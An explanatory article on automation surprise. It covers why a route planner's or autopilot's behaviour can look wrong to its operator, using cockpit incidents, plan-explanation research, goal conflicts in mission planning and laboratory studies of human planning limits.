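# Automation surprise: why a decision aid's better plan can look wrong to its operator

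## What automation surprise means when a machine proposes a plan

Automation surprise occurs when an automated system behaves differently from what its operator expected. The best-known cases come from airliner cockpits, where an autopilot may climb past the altitude at which the crew expected it to level off, or stay level when they expected it to descend. It can also happen with a machine that only gives advice, such as software that proposes delivery routes, work rosters or production schedules for a person to accept or reject. A proposal that looks wrong to that person may be wrong, but it may also be the better plan by goals the person would accept, and look wrong because the person overlooked something or could not keep all of it in mind at once.

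The basic terms are easiest to understand through a small example, in which a courier's phone app proposes the order of the day's stops.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision aid | A system that recommends a plan or action and leaves the decision to a person | The app proposes an order for the day's stops |
| Operator | The person who reviews, accepts, changes or rejects what the machine proposes | The courier looks at the proposed order and decides whether to drive it |
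| Mental model | The operator's internal picture of the problem and of how the machine works, which the operator uses to predict what should happen | The courier believes that the app always starts with the nearest stop |
| Working memory | The small store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking | The courier repeats a door code on the way upstairs, and loses it when the phone rings |
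| Hard constraint | A condition that the plan must meet | A pharmacy accepts no deliveries after noon |
| Soft constraint | A condition that the plan may break at a cost | A customer would like the parcel before ten but will take it later |
| Objective function | The formula by which a planner scores plans | Minutes on the road, plus ten for each customer's wish that the route ignores; the lowest total wins |
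| Override | The operator's rejection or alteration of a recommended plan | The courier moves the pharmacy to the end of the route |

A hard constraint excludes any plan that violates it, such as a route that reaches the pharmacy at one o'clock, however short that route is. The objective function ranks the remaining plans and includes soft constraints as penalties.

An operator's mental model always leaves out some details of the system. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, points out that it should omit any detail the operator does not need to run the system. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward (1999) report in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that diagrams of the full logic of an airliner's automatic flight system run to dozens of pages, and pilots apparently get by with much simpler versions. Leaving out a detail does harm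 only when that detail changes what the system does next.

### From the cockpit to a general definition

In *Flight-Deck Automation*, Wiener and Curry (1980) argued that aviation now had to ask whether a function should be automated, rather than whether engineers could automate it. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, reported on three years of work with Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines. The pilots were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight. Later writers often returned to the questions these pilots asked about the automation: what is it doing now, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? A decade later, Hutchins and colleagues found that 757 pilots at another airline still agreed mildly that the automation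 surprised them.

The phrase comes from the title of a handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (1997), by Sarter, Woods and Billings. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) applied it to situations in which the flight system takes an action the crew did not expect, or omits one they did expect. They judged the danger greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model of it has gaps, and the feedback about its present and future behaviour is weak. Crews generally discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for instance when the aircraft flies past the point where the descent should have begun, and by then they may have little time to recover.

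Rushby analyses an incident from a NASA simulator study that fits all three conditions. A crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed a capture mode that stops the climb at the selected altitude. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to the mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, which disarmed the capture mode. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the wheel that sets the rate of climb. Before the switch, this would have changed only how fast the aircraft climbed, but now it cancelled the levelling-off and left nothing to stop the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain remarked, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," and pressed the button that holds the current altitude. The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

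The only warning that the capture mode had disarmed was a small display window that changed from "ALT" to blank. The captain's explanation was also wrong, since the mode had armed and then disarmed. An operator can notice a surprise and still misunderstand it.

The usual definition comes from such cases. In Rushby's version, an automation surprise occurs when a system behaves differently from what its operator's mental model predicted. Some researchers define it more narrowly. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) describe the surprise as the end result of a deviation between expectation and behaviour that the crew discovers only after noticing something strange, possibly when serious consequences have already followed. This definition requires the discovery to come late, which suits the cockpit but would exclude every case in which a person sees a strange plan before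 anyone carries it out. Rushby's definition covers those cases if a proposal counts as behaviour of the system.

A second term, expectation failure, describes the moment when the operator meets such a proposal. One source of the term is early artificial intelligence and the psychology of memory. Schank (1996), in *Information Is Surprises*, uses it to explain what makes something worth knowing. People understand familiar sequences of events through "scripts", mental structures from which they infer what comes next, and in Schank's view scripts are interesting when they fail. A diner wants to know why if the waiter brings no food, or if the food is extraordinarily good. Related work goes back to around 1980. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, describes how a restaurant where customers pay before they eat reminds a visitor of an earlier one with the same rule, which helps the visitor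 predict what will happen in the new one. Riesbeck, in *Failure-Driven Reminding for Incremental Learning*, presented a program that stored each failure of a rule for understanding stories together with its correction, and retrieved both when the rule failed again.

Schank treats an expectation failure above all as an occasion to learn. For decision aids, the term can be used more narrowly to mean the moment when a proposed plan differs from the one the operator expected. This definition covers good plans as well as bad ones, because an expectation can also fail when the outcome is good, as it did for the diner who had an excellent meal.

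### A plan that still awaits a decision

In the altitude incident, the machine had already acted by the time the captain noticed. With a decision aid, the operator sees the plan first, and nothing happens until the operator agrees to it. The first of Woods and Sarter's three conditions, that the machine acts on its own, therefore does not apply. The other two remain. The operator may have a poor understanding of how the planner arrives at its plans, and a screen that shows only the finished plan does little to correct it.

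The operator gains time this way but loses a source of evidence. A pilot cleared for 5,000 feet can see that an aircraft at 5,200 is in the wrong place, but a courier who is shown an odd route in the morning can judge it only against her own idea of the day. Whether she follows that route or her own, she will rarely find out how the other would have gone, so a bad habit of accepting or rejecting routes can go uncorrected for years.

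When an aircraft flies through its assigned altitude, something has gone wrong, but an unexpected plan may be what the company bought the software for. If the software only proposed plans that operators would have made anyway, it would save them effort but could not improve their plans.

The two situations sometimes overlap. Some planners carry out a proposal unless the operator objects within a set time, so a busy operator may find the plan already under way. But the most important case for decision aids is when a person must judge the plan before it starts.

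### Four cases and two errors

The proposed plan is either better or worse than the operator's own, and the operator either accepts or rejects it. (A tie makes no difference to the result, and an operator who alters a plan may end up with something better than both.)

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's plan is better | The operator gains from the aid | Error: the operator loses a better plan |
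| The machine's plan is worse | Error: the operator carries out a worse plan | The override prevents a loss |

The two errors correspond to what Parasuraman and Riley called disuse and misuse in 1997. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, as when operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and gave up part of the benefit. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

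Disuse and misuse describe how people use a system in general, whereas the table describes single decisions. Rejecting a better plan is an instance of disuse, and accepting a worse one is an instance of misuse. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) links the two levels by tracing both patterns to wrong choices between doing a task manually and using automation. One cause it lists is that operators misjudge the value of the alternatives, which is also how someone comes to reject a better plan.

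Past experience can lead an operator to rely on automation too little or too much. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Overreliance can develop when automation has been reliable. De Boer and Dekker quote a definition from the literature that ties automation bias to a long period in which highly reliable automation worked properly before its first failure.

"Misuse" and "disuse" both sound like criticisms of the operator, but the operator may not be at fault. Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance, and they hold that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Woods and Sarter go further, rejecting the choice between "human error" and "over-automation" and treating cockpit surprises as breakdowns in coordination between people and machines. An operator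 may reject a better plan because the screen showed no reason for it. That decision still belongs in the upper right cell of the table, but the remedy may be to change the screen.

An operator cannot tell from surprise alone which of the cases she is in. Suppose the app sends the courier past the nearest stop and straight to the pharmacy across town. If she has forgotten that the pharmacy accepts nothing after noon, the app's plan is better and she is mistaken. If a bridge on the way closed this morning and the app's map does not show it, her own plan is better and she is right to override the app. She feels the same surprise both times. *The Role of Surprise in Learning*, a 2019 article, describes a view of surprise as a process of "sense making" or "explanation finding". If that view is right, the courier's surprise means that she lacks an explanation for the plan, whether or not the plan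 is good.

Surprise can still carry some information about whether a plan is worse, but how much depends on the quality of the aid. Suppose an aid makes 100 proposals, of which 90 are better than the operator's own plan and 10 are worse, and that 30 of the better plans and 9 of the worse ones surprise the operator. A worse plan is then far more likely to surprise the operator than a better one (90% against 33%), but 30 of the 39 surprises come from better plans. An operator who rejects every surprising plan gives up 30 improvements to avoid 9 losses, which is worthwhile only if the average loss avoided is more than 3.3 times the average gain given up. If a poor aid instead proposed 30 better plans and 70 worse ones, with the same rates of surprise, 63 of the 73 surprises would come from worse plans, and rejecting them all would usually be sensible.

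An operator new to a system does not know which of these two aids they are using. Alarms pose the same base-rate problem. Parasuraman and Riley observe that designers often ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they set the balance between false alarms and missed events.

All of this assumes that one plan is better than the other, and "better" always means better by some stated goals. Suppose that the app's route takes 200 minutes and ignores one customer's wish, while the courier's takes 215 minutes and ignores none. If each ignored wish adds ten minutes to a route's score, the app's route scores 210 and is better than the courier's. If the courier thinks that annoying a customer is as bad as thirty extra minutes, the app's route scores 230 and is worse. The order changes at fifteen minutes. Both calculations are correct, and if her company would also endorse thirty, she is right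 to override the app and the formula is wrong. If she would agree to ten on reflection and simply dislikes the look of the route, she is giving up a better plan.

The comparison also has to be based on the information available to the operator and the machine at the time. A route that was the better choice at eight can fail because an accident blocks the main road at eleven, and a poor plan can succeed by luck.

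## How two pictures of the same problem give different best plans

If an operator and a planner work from different goals or facts, both can compare the plans correctly and still disagree about which is best. Human-factors researchers, computer scientists who work on automated planning, and a specialist in software verification have each described this mismatch formally. Their accounts are easiest to compare on one small problem.

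### A route that looks thirty minutes too long

A van leaves depot D on a straight road. Stops A, B and C lie 10, 20 and 40 minutes' drive from the depot, each stop takes 5 minutes, and the route ends at the last stop. The delivery to C is due by minute 40. A plan gets 1 penalty point for each minute of driving and 4 for each minute of lateness at C.

The operator counts only driving time, so she expects D-A-B-C, which takes 40 minutes. The planner proposes D-C-B-A, which takes the van past two customers without stopping, to the far end of the road, and then back. This route takes 70 minutes of driving, so it looks 30 minutes worse to her. With lateness included, the six possible orders compare as follows.

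| Order | Minutes of driving | Van reaches C at minute | Lateness charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-A-B-C | 40 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| D-A-C-B | 60 | 45 | 20 | 80 |
| D-B-A-C | 60 | 70 | 120 | 180 |
| D-B-C-A | 70 | 45 | 20 | 90 |
| D-C-A-B | 80 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| D-C-B-A | 70 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

On the operator's route, the van reaches A at minute 10 and leaves at 15, reaches B at 25 and leaves at 30, and arrives at C at minute 50. Ten minutes of lateness add 40 to the cost, for a total of 80. The planner's route costs 70, the lowest of the six routes.

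The surprising route, D-C-B-A, costs 70 by both the operator's calculation and the planner's. The route she had in mind costs 40 by her calculation but 80 by the planner's. If she checks D-C-B-A for a mistake, she will not find one.

She is leaving out the charge for lateness and the time spent at the stops, and she has to account for both before the planner's route looks better to her. If she knows about the charge but still counts only driving, she calculates that D-A-B-C reaches C at minute 40, exactly on time, so she expects no charge. If she remembers the stops but not the charge, every route becomes 15 minutes longer and D-A-B-C keeps its lead of 30.

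### The cost of one plan in two models

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines this situation in general terms. In automated planning, a model of a problem consists of the facts that hold at the start, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, effects, and preconditions that must hold before it can be used. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, or infinity if the plan does not reach the goal. A plan is optimal if no other plan costs less.

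The paper uses two models of the same problem. The machine plans with M_R (R for robot), and M_H is the human's version of it. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C_min(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The machine's best plan looks wrong to the human when

C(π, M_R) = C_min(M_R), but C(π, M_H) > C_min(M_H).

For the van, π is D-C-B-A, with a cost of 70 in both M_R and M_H. That is the minimum cost in M_R, but the minimum in M_H is 40.

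Chakraborti and colleagues list several ways the human's model can differ from the planner's. The human may not know the planner's actual goal, may be wrong about the current state, or may have a different idea of what the actions require and do. Their example of the last kind is a warehouse robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Asked to carry a block to another place, Fetch plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put down the block. A person who does not know about the tucking expects only the other three actions. If each action costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4 in the human's model, where the best plan costs 3. In the robot's model the three-action plan has infinite cost, because the robot cannot move with its arm out. This person has left out a hard constraint, unlike the van's operator, who left out a soft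 one.

Learning more true facts about a robot does not always bring a person's plan closer to the robot's. Suppose she learns that the robot must tuck its arm before moving, so the four-action plan now makes sense to her. If she then learns that the torso must also be low, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate crouching action and the plan will look wrong again.

The inequality is very strict. A 41-minute plan counts as wrong if the best one takes 40 minutes, although few operators would object to one extra minute. The inequality also excludes surprises between equally good plans. An operator who expects one 40-minute route and receives another has had an expectation failure, but the inequality does not hold because both routes take the same time in her model.

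The approach also assumes that the planner has the human's model in the same formal language as its own. The authors acknowledge that in practice the machine would have to learn the human's model. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) lists this assumption and the restriction to optimal solutions among the approach's limits. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the assumption and has the robot infer the human's model over several rounds of explanation and reply, but it still requires that model to be a logic program.

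No people took part in the 2017 experiments. The researchers made the "human" models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from three standard test problems, then measured the length of the explanations and the time their algorithms took to find them. The experiments show that the calculations can be done, but random deletions don't tell us what real operators leave out. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), introduces the inequality by calling it "conceivable" that the machine's plan costs more in the human's model than the plan the human would choose.

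### Three reasons for the same objection

When the van's operator objects that D-C-B-A is thirty minutes too long, her objection may have any of three sources.

| Source of the gap | In the van example | What could settle the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different goals | She does not think that lateness at C matters as much as the formula implies | A decision about which goals count |
| Different facts or constraints | She does not know how long the stops take, or the planner has an outdated deadline | Checking the facts |
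| The same model, but less power to compute its consequences | She knows every figure but has not worked out all six orders | Finishing the calculation |

The sources can also combine. An operator who cannot track elapsed time in her head may leave out the stops to simplify the sum, so her limited capacity causes a fact to be missing from her picture of the problem.

### When the planner has the wrong facts

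Suppose the customer at C called this morning to cancel the deadline, and nobody entered the change into the planner. The planner still proposes D-C-B-A, and the operator is as surprised as before, since by her count that route takes 70 minutes and her own, D-A-B-C, takes 40. This time she is right, because without the deadline the planner's route wastes 30 minutes.

M_R and M_H are the same in both versions of the story, so the inequality holds in both with the same numbers. To find out which plan is better, we have to evaluate both plans under the actual facts and the goals the operator would accept. The planner's route is 10 better if the deadline stands and 30 worse if it does not.

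An operator who suspects a cancellation but cannot reach the customer can still use these figures. D-C-B-A costs 70 either way, while her own route, D-A-B-C, costs 80 with the deadline and 40 without it. Her route has the lower expected cost if the chance of a cancellation is more than one in four.

Researchers who study how machines should explain their plans usually assume that the machine's model is correct. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) states this assumption explicitly and adds that a robot that knew its model was wrong should have updated it already. That is reasonable for errors the machine can detect, but the planner has no record of a phone call that nobody entered. The paper also notes that giving an explanation may expose an error in the robot's model. If the planner gave the deadline at C as the reason for its route, the operator could reply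 that the deadline no longer applied.

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) make a similar point about goals in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*. They argue that a machine's estimate of what people want is never fully accurate, and that explanations are partly a chance for people to correct it.

### When the two sides have different goals

The best-developed account of conflicting goals comes from work on military planning software. In the early 2000s the US Navy was funding automation that would let a small team direct many unmanned vehicles. Operators would enter goals and constraints, and the software would assign tasks and plan paths. Experts who tried these systems sometimes questioned the plans. They had difficulty specifying a mission in the form the software required and understanding how and why it arrived at its plans.

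Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, traced part of this trouble to the way people enter goals. They describe the work as a control loop. A person sets goals, the automation plans and acts, and both of them monitor the situation for "error", meaning a departure from the goals that would call for a change of plan. The two do not measure error against the same goals, however:

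- Explicit goals are those the operator enters, such as identifying threats in a region. Both sides have them.
- Implicit goals are those the operator holds but does not enter, such as not alerting the enemy.
- Pre-programmed goals are those already built into the software, such as using as little fuel as possible.

The operator therefore judges a plan by the explicit and implicit goals, while the software scores it by the explicit and pre-programmed ones. Suppose the shortest path to the region crosses an area that enemy sensors cover. The software calculates almost no error for that path, because it reaches the region and saves fuel. The commander finds a large error in it, because the enemy will notice the vehicle. A long detour around the sensors has a large error according to the software but almost none according to the commander. On some missions the commander also wants to save fuel,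 and then the pre-programmed goal causes no conflict.

Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow as the automation carries out its plan, because each further action serves a combination of goals that the operator does not share. An operator who reviews the whole plan beforehand sees the full mismatch at once, and the plan seems to ignore something obvious.

An operator's goals can also change after she has entered them into the software. At the start of a mission, a commander may forbid the vehicle to enter any area where the enemy could detect it or shoot it down. Later, she may be willing to risk detection to get an important picture, but not to risk losing the vehicle. The software may still enforce both limits equally, because that was her original instruction.

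The van's operator could have an implicit goal too. Suppose the driver lives next to C, and letting him finish there is worth 15 minutes to her, but she has never entered this into the planner. D-A-B-C then totals 65 by her goals (80 minus 15), which beats 70, even with the lateness charge and the stops included. She has made no mistake about the facts or the sums, and if the company shares her view of the driver's convenience, she is right to override the planner.

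When goals conflict, the researchers tend to favor the operator's. They count the explicit and implicit goals as the true goals of a mission, so by their standard saving fuel matters only if the commander would want it. But a pre-programmed goal may also be one she would endorse if she thought of it, such as keeping enough fuel for the return flight.

The paper presents this account as a theory and uses it to argue for displays that also show what influences the software. It reports no experiment that separates goal conflicts from other causes. The evidence that operators questioned plans comes from the Navy programme's own review and includes no count.

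People can also get their explicit goals wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies reward functions, which are formulas that score a machine's behaviour. A person picks a formula that would produce the outcome she wants if the world and the machine were as she believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan call the formula misspecified if at least one of the machine's best courses of action under it fails to meet her expectations in the actual situation.

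In their example, a machine can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has confused the two. The machine cannot act again after the press, so the reward has to attach to the press itself. The supervisor would therefore approve only reward formulas that favor the wrong switch. The authors conclude that in such cases it makes no sense to look for a single "true" reward function, and that the machine should aim for the outcome she expected.

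The same thing can happen with the van without surprising the operator. Suppose she sets the penalty for lateness herself, at 2 a minute. Counting only driving, she believes D-A-B-C reaches C on time, so the penalty seems high enough. With the stops included, D-A-B-C totals 60 and D-C-B-A still totals 70. The planner therefore proposes D-A-B-C, the route she expected. She accepts it, and the van arrives at C ten minutes late. With any penalty above 3 a minute, the planner would have proposed D-C-B-A and surprised her.

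### When the operator cannot finish the calculation

An operator may share all of the planner's goals and facts and still expect a different plan. Suppose the van's operator knows about the deadline, the charge and the stops. She starts with D-A-B-C, works out that it costs 80, and tries to improve it by swapping neighbouring stops. Swapping B and C also costs 80, and swapping A and B costs 180. Neither swap lowers the cost, so she keeps her route. The best order is the reverse of hers, which she can't reach with a single swap of neighbours.

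With three stops, she could write out all six orders in a few minutes, but ten stops have 3,628,800 possible orders, too many to check by hand.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, treat this as a separate reason why people need explanations. Let A be the planner's algorithm, A_H the human's own reasoning, Π the planning problem and τ the property that the plan should have, such as being optimal. Then

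A: Π × τ → π, but A_H: Π × τ ↛ π.

The algorithm and the person start from the same problem, but only the algorithm reaches the plan π. According to the survey, users have considerably less computational ability than a planner, and they need no explanation when their model and reasoning both match the planner's.

The two-model inequality cannot represent this case. If M_R and M_H are identical, a plan that is optimal in one is optimal in the other, so the inequality never holds. The operator is still surprised because she has not worked out what her own model implies. In their 2017 paper, Chakraborti and colleagues ruled this problem out by assuming that the human has the same computing power as the planner. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people are not necessarily perfectly rational, but add that explanations that assume perfect rationality have proved useful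 in studies.

An operator who lacks a fact can change her mind as soon as she hears it, but one who already has all the facts gains nothing from hearing them again. She needs help comparing the plans, such as a step-by-step evaluation of the route she had in mind. None of these formal accounts gives the number of conditions a person can combine unaided, which has to be found by experiment.

### Searching for the point of divergence

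The planning account begins with a plan that has already surprised someone. Rushby worked on finding such surprises in advance, while designers can still change the system. He describes the machine and the operator's mental model as two state machines, each a list of possible states and the events that cause moves between them. A program then runs both through every possible sequence of events and reports any sequence after which they disagree. Engineers already used this technique, called model checking, to find faults in computer hardware and communication protocols.

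His test case was the incident in which an aircraft climbed through its assigned altitude after the capture mode had disarmed itself. The description of the autopilot needs only two variables, one for which of four modes controls the climb and one for whether the capture mode is on. The mental model needs only one variable, for whether the pilot believes that the aircraft will stop at the selected altitude. In this model, once the pilot switches the capture mode on, it stays on until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot switches it off.

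Four of the six rules cover pilot actions, and the other two cover the aircraft nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. Rushby then adds a condition for agreement, that the pilot should believe the aircraft will capture the altitude exactly when the capture mode is on or the autopilot is already levelling off.

The program found a violation in about a quarter of a second on a computer of the time. It was the same sequence that had surprised the crew in the simulator. At the end of the sequence, the mental model still includes a capture, but the autopilot has none.

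Rushby then tested a repair that two other researchers had proposed after examining the design by hand, which was to keep the capture mode on until the aircraft was holding its altitude. The program found a new disagreement, because a pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button while climbing would now switch off the capture without expecting to. He corrected that and found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button a second time while the autopilot was levelling off, the pilot would believe the capture was off, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Once he made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, the program searched all seven remaining states and found no disagreement.

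He also made the pilot forgetful by adding a rule that could reverse the pilot's belief about the capture at any moment. Disagreements appeared in many places. He then gave the pilot a light that showed whether the capture was on, and had the pilot check it before doing anything. This removed the disagreements from the points that mattered, which were those immediately after a pilot's action.

The same kind of search works on the van, varying only the deadline at C and comparing the planner's formula with the operator's count of driving time. If C is due at minute 42.5 or later, no order beats D-A-B-C by either method, so it does no harm that the operator ignores stops and lateness. If C is due any earlier, the planner's best route is D-C-B-A. An operator who has only worked with late deadlines could use her method for years without a problem, then see her first strange route when a customer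 asks for an earlier delivery.

A search like this finds situations likely to surprise an operator, but does not show whether the operator or the automation is right. In the cockpit, designers can respond by changing the machine, its displays or the pilots' training. With a planner, the sensible response depends on whether the operator's simple method or the planner's formula leaves out something important.

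The method needs a written mental model, but nobody can observe an operator's mental model directly. Rushby based his on what a pilot might plausibly believe, and argues that this is enough to find designs that make errors more likely. He suggests training materials as another source. He does not claim that his description matches the real autopilot, and he notes that the method cannot detect problems that arise because an operator fails to recall the right mental model or has too much to attend to. If a search finds no problems, that result applies only to the mental models that someone wrote down.

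Rushby's search covers every possible sequence of events but does not estimate how often any of them occurs. The planning account and the Navy model do not give frequencies either. All three explain how a good plan can look wrong to a competent operator, but only observing people at work can show how often this happens and how often the operator who objects is right.

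## Laboratory studies of how people plan under many constraints

One extra condition can make a problem too complex for a person to work out in their head, and psychologists have tried to find that limit. For *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, the interaction is two-way if rain delays a van only during rush hour, and three-way if this happens only on the road through the centre. Participants had to consider all the variables together, so they could not make the task much easier by splitting it into parts.

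Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions. With five-way interactions, the participants did no better than chance, although they were academics used to such data, according to the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005). Their confidence fell too, according to a University of Queensland news release (2005). In the release, Halford warned that a worker with too many variables to consider may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. The experiment did not test this warning, because the participants only read graphs and did not make plans.

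### Minesweeper with a small memory

Most planning problems can be partly split up, so people have to choose which parts to combine. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose*, Cheyette, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a variant of the computer game Minesweeper. The board hides mines, and each number on an open square is the count of mines in the surrounding squares. A player usually has to combine several numbers to find a mine, and a deduction in one corner can depend on another far away.

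The researchers used twelve boards of 7 by 7 squares, with 10 mines and between 12 and 19 squares still closed. In the first experiment, the computer chose the order of the squares. It highlighted a square, the participant said whether it held a mine, and the computer revealed the correct answer before highlighting the next one. The researchers recruited 114 people and excluded 11 for poor or hasty answers.

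Each participant played half the boards in a helpful order, which required combining little new information at each step, and the other half in an order that demanded more memory. Some participants could see the earlier answers on the board throughout, while the others had to remember them.

At the start of a board, the odds of a correct answer were a little under half as high in the unhelpful order as in the helpful one. Hiding the earlier answers made no significant difference at first, when there was little to remember, but accuracy then declined as the game went on. Participants who could see the answers stayed accurate in the helpful order and improved in the unhelpful one. Everyone had been told the same correct answers, so the decline came from having to remember them.

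Koenen and Varma (2023), in *Adaptivity and optimization under constraints*, found no such benefit from pen and paper when 45 students built towers from coloured blocks. Students who made notes found the best solution about as often as those who did not. But the students chose whether to make notes, and those who found the task harder may have written more. Cheyette and colleagues' result is stronger evidence because they assigned people to the two conditions at random. However, their screen kept a perfect record, which people's own notes might not match.

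In the second experiment, 55 people played the same boards in any order they liked. They could see the numbers only through a 3-by-3 window that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where each player was looking. The players got 92% of the squares right on average and took 141 seconds per board.

Cheyette and colleagues compared these players with a computer model that has a fixed amount of memory. The model starts with one number on the board and lists every arrangement of mines that fits it. It then adds another number and removes the arrangements that no longer fit. To remember A possible arrangements of V squares, it needs

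log₂ (2^V choose A) bits.

Suppose a "1" touches three closed squares. The mine could be in any of the three, and remembering these three arrangements takes 5.8 bits. A second "1" touches three closed squares, one of which it shares with the first. Together, the two numbers touch five squares and allow five arrangements. One has a single mine on the shared square, and the other four have two mines, one next to each number, with the shared square empty. Remembering all five takes 17.6 bits.

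The model matched the players best with a memory of 13.8 bits, enough for only three of the five arrangements. It drops arrangements at random when they do not all fit. If it drops the one with the mine on the shared square, it will wrongly classify that square as safe.

The model also estimates how much it will forget. Before adding a number, it compares the information the step is expected to provide with the time it would take and the possibilities that would probably be lost from memory. If no step appears worthwhile, the model tends to clear its memory and start on another part of the board.

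The researchers fitted the model to half the data and tested it on the other half. Giving it unlimited memory made its predictions far worse, lowering the log likelihood (a measure of fit) by 30,544. Removing its estimate of its own forgetting lowered it by 9,915, and removing the penalty for time lowered it by 2,331. The full model predicted when players would first solve a square fairly well (a correlation of 0.75), but was less accurate about which squares they would get wrong at a given moment (0.49). The 13.8 bits is not a direct measurement of human memory, because players also had to remember the numbers outside the small window, which may have affected the estimate.

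### Why a map is easier than a web of constraints

People do much better on the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In *Human performance and strategies while solving an aircraft routing and sequencing problem*, Argyle, Houghton and colleagues (2018) cite several studies in which people quickly found near-optimal tours, but add that performance on such problems falls as complexity grows.

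Pizlo and Stefanov (2013), in *Solving Large Problems with a Small Working Memory*, showed with a computer model that planning a tour through many cities need not take much memory. Their model groups nearby cities into clusters, plans a rough tour through the clusters and then fills in the detail. It stores only two to five clusters at a time. This does not prove that people solve the problem the same way.

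A map helps people plan a route because they can see which cities form clusters, and because the order of stops within one cluster usually has little effect on the order in another. In ordinary Minesweeper, the player can also see the whole board, but not which arrangements of mines are still possible, and working out whether one square holds a mine can change what is possible several squares away.

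Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *How Well Can Humans Approximate Optimality in Computationally Hard Problems?*, removed the visual help and varied the problem. They asked 24 people to plan tours of ten cities, with 90 seconds for each. In one version, the travel times matched distances on a flat surface, but the researchers scrambled the cities' positions on the screen. In the other, the times were random numbers. The participants knew that the positions were unrelated to the times. A third task was to find the fastest route between two cities within a spending limit.

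| Task | Best possible time divided by the participant's time (average) | Attempts that found the best solution |
|---|---|---|
| Route with a spending limit | 0.87 | 56% |
| Tour with flat-surface distances | 0.83 | 4% |
| Tour with random times | 0.69 | 4% |

A score of 0.83 corresponds to a tour about a fifth longer than the best one, and 0.69 to a tour about 44% longer. Distances on a flat surface limit how much a poor choice can lengthen the tour, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. With random times, a quick first step can force a very slow one later. Tours picked at random also fell less far short of the best with flat-surface distances (45% on average) than with random times (63%). Part of the difference in scores therefore comes from the problem rather than from better reasoning.

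People did best on the task with the extra constraint. The spending limit may have helped by ruling out many routes, but these problems also had short solutions, which may have made them easier. In an experiment by Argyle and colleagues, 30 novices directed aircraft around an airport in a game. They were more likely to find the best solution when the objective left them less flexibility. The number of constraints is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, because a constraint can help by removing options or give a person more to remember by linking distant choices.

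### Nearly the best value, with different contents

In the knapsack problem, a person chooses items to carry, each with a value and a weight, and tries to get the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit. Murawski and Bossaerts (2016), in *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total weight and value of the chosen items.

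Participants found the best set in 37% of attempts, but their sets averaged 97.4% of the best value. Filling the knapsack at random would have achieved 85.3%. The success rate ranged from about 3% on the hardest problem to 74% on the easiest.

People tended to start with the items that had the most value for their weight. This strategy can fail. Suppose a bag holds 10 kg, item A weighs 6 kg and is worth 84, and items B and C weigh 5 kg each and are worth 45 each. A has the most value per kilogram, but once it is in the bag nothing else fits, so the total is 84. B and C together are worth 90, but to choose them a person would have to start with an item that has less value per kilogram than A.

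Murawski and Bossaerts measured a problem's difficulty by the smallest number of items a solver must fix in this way before the simple rule leads to the best set. Success fell as this number rose, which also happened in an earlier study with 124 people. They attribute the fall partly to working memory, because harder problems require people to consider replacing several items at once. But they did not measure each person's memory, and eight problems were too few to separate the effect of memory from difficulty with the arithmetic.

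In the example, the bag with A has 93% of the best bag's value but shares no items with it. In the experiment's problems, too, a set's value was only weakly correlated with the number of items separating it from the best set (average correlation −0.22). A machine's proposal may therefore look nothing like the operator's own plan, even when the operator's plan is almost as good.

Participants also rarely reconsidered their early choices. Most of the items they removed were recent additions, and the first full knapsack they tried strongly influenced how close they came to the best set. Murawski and Bossaerts suggest that some people forgot why they had chosen an early item and kept it because they assumed they had chosen it for a good reason.

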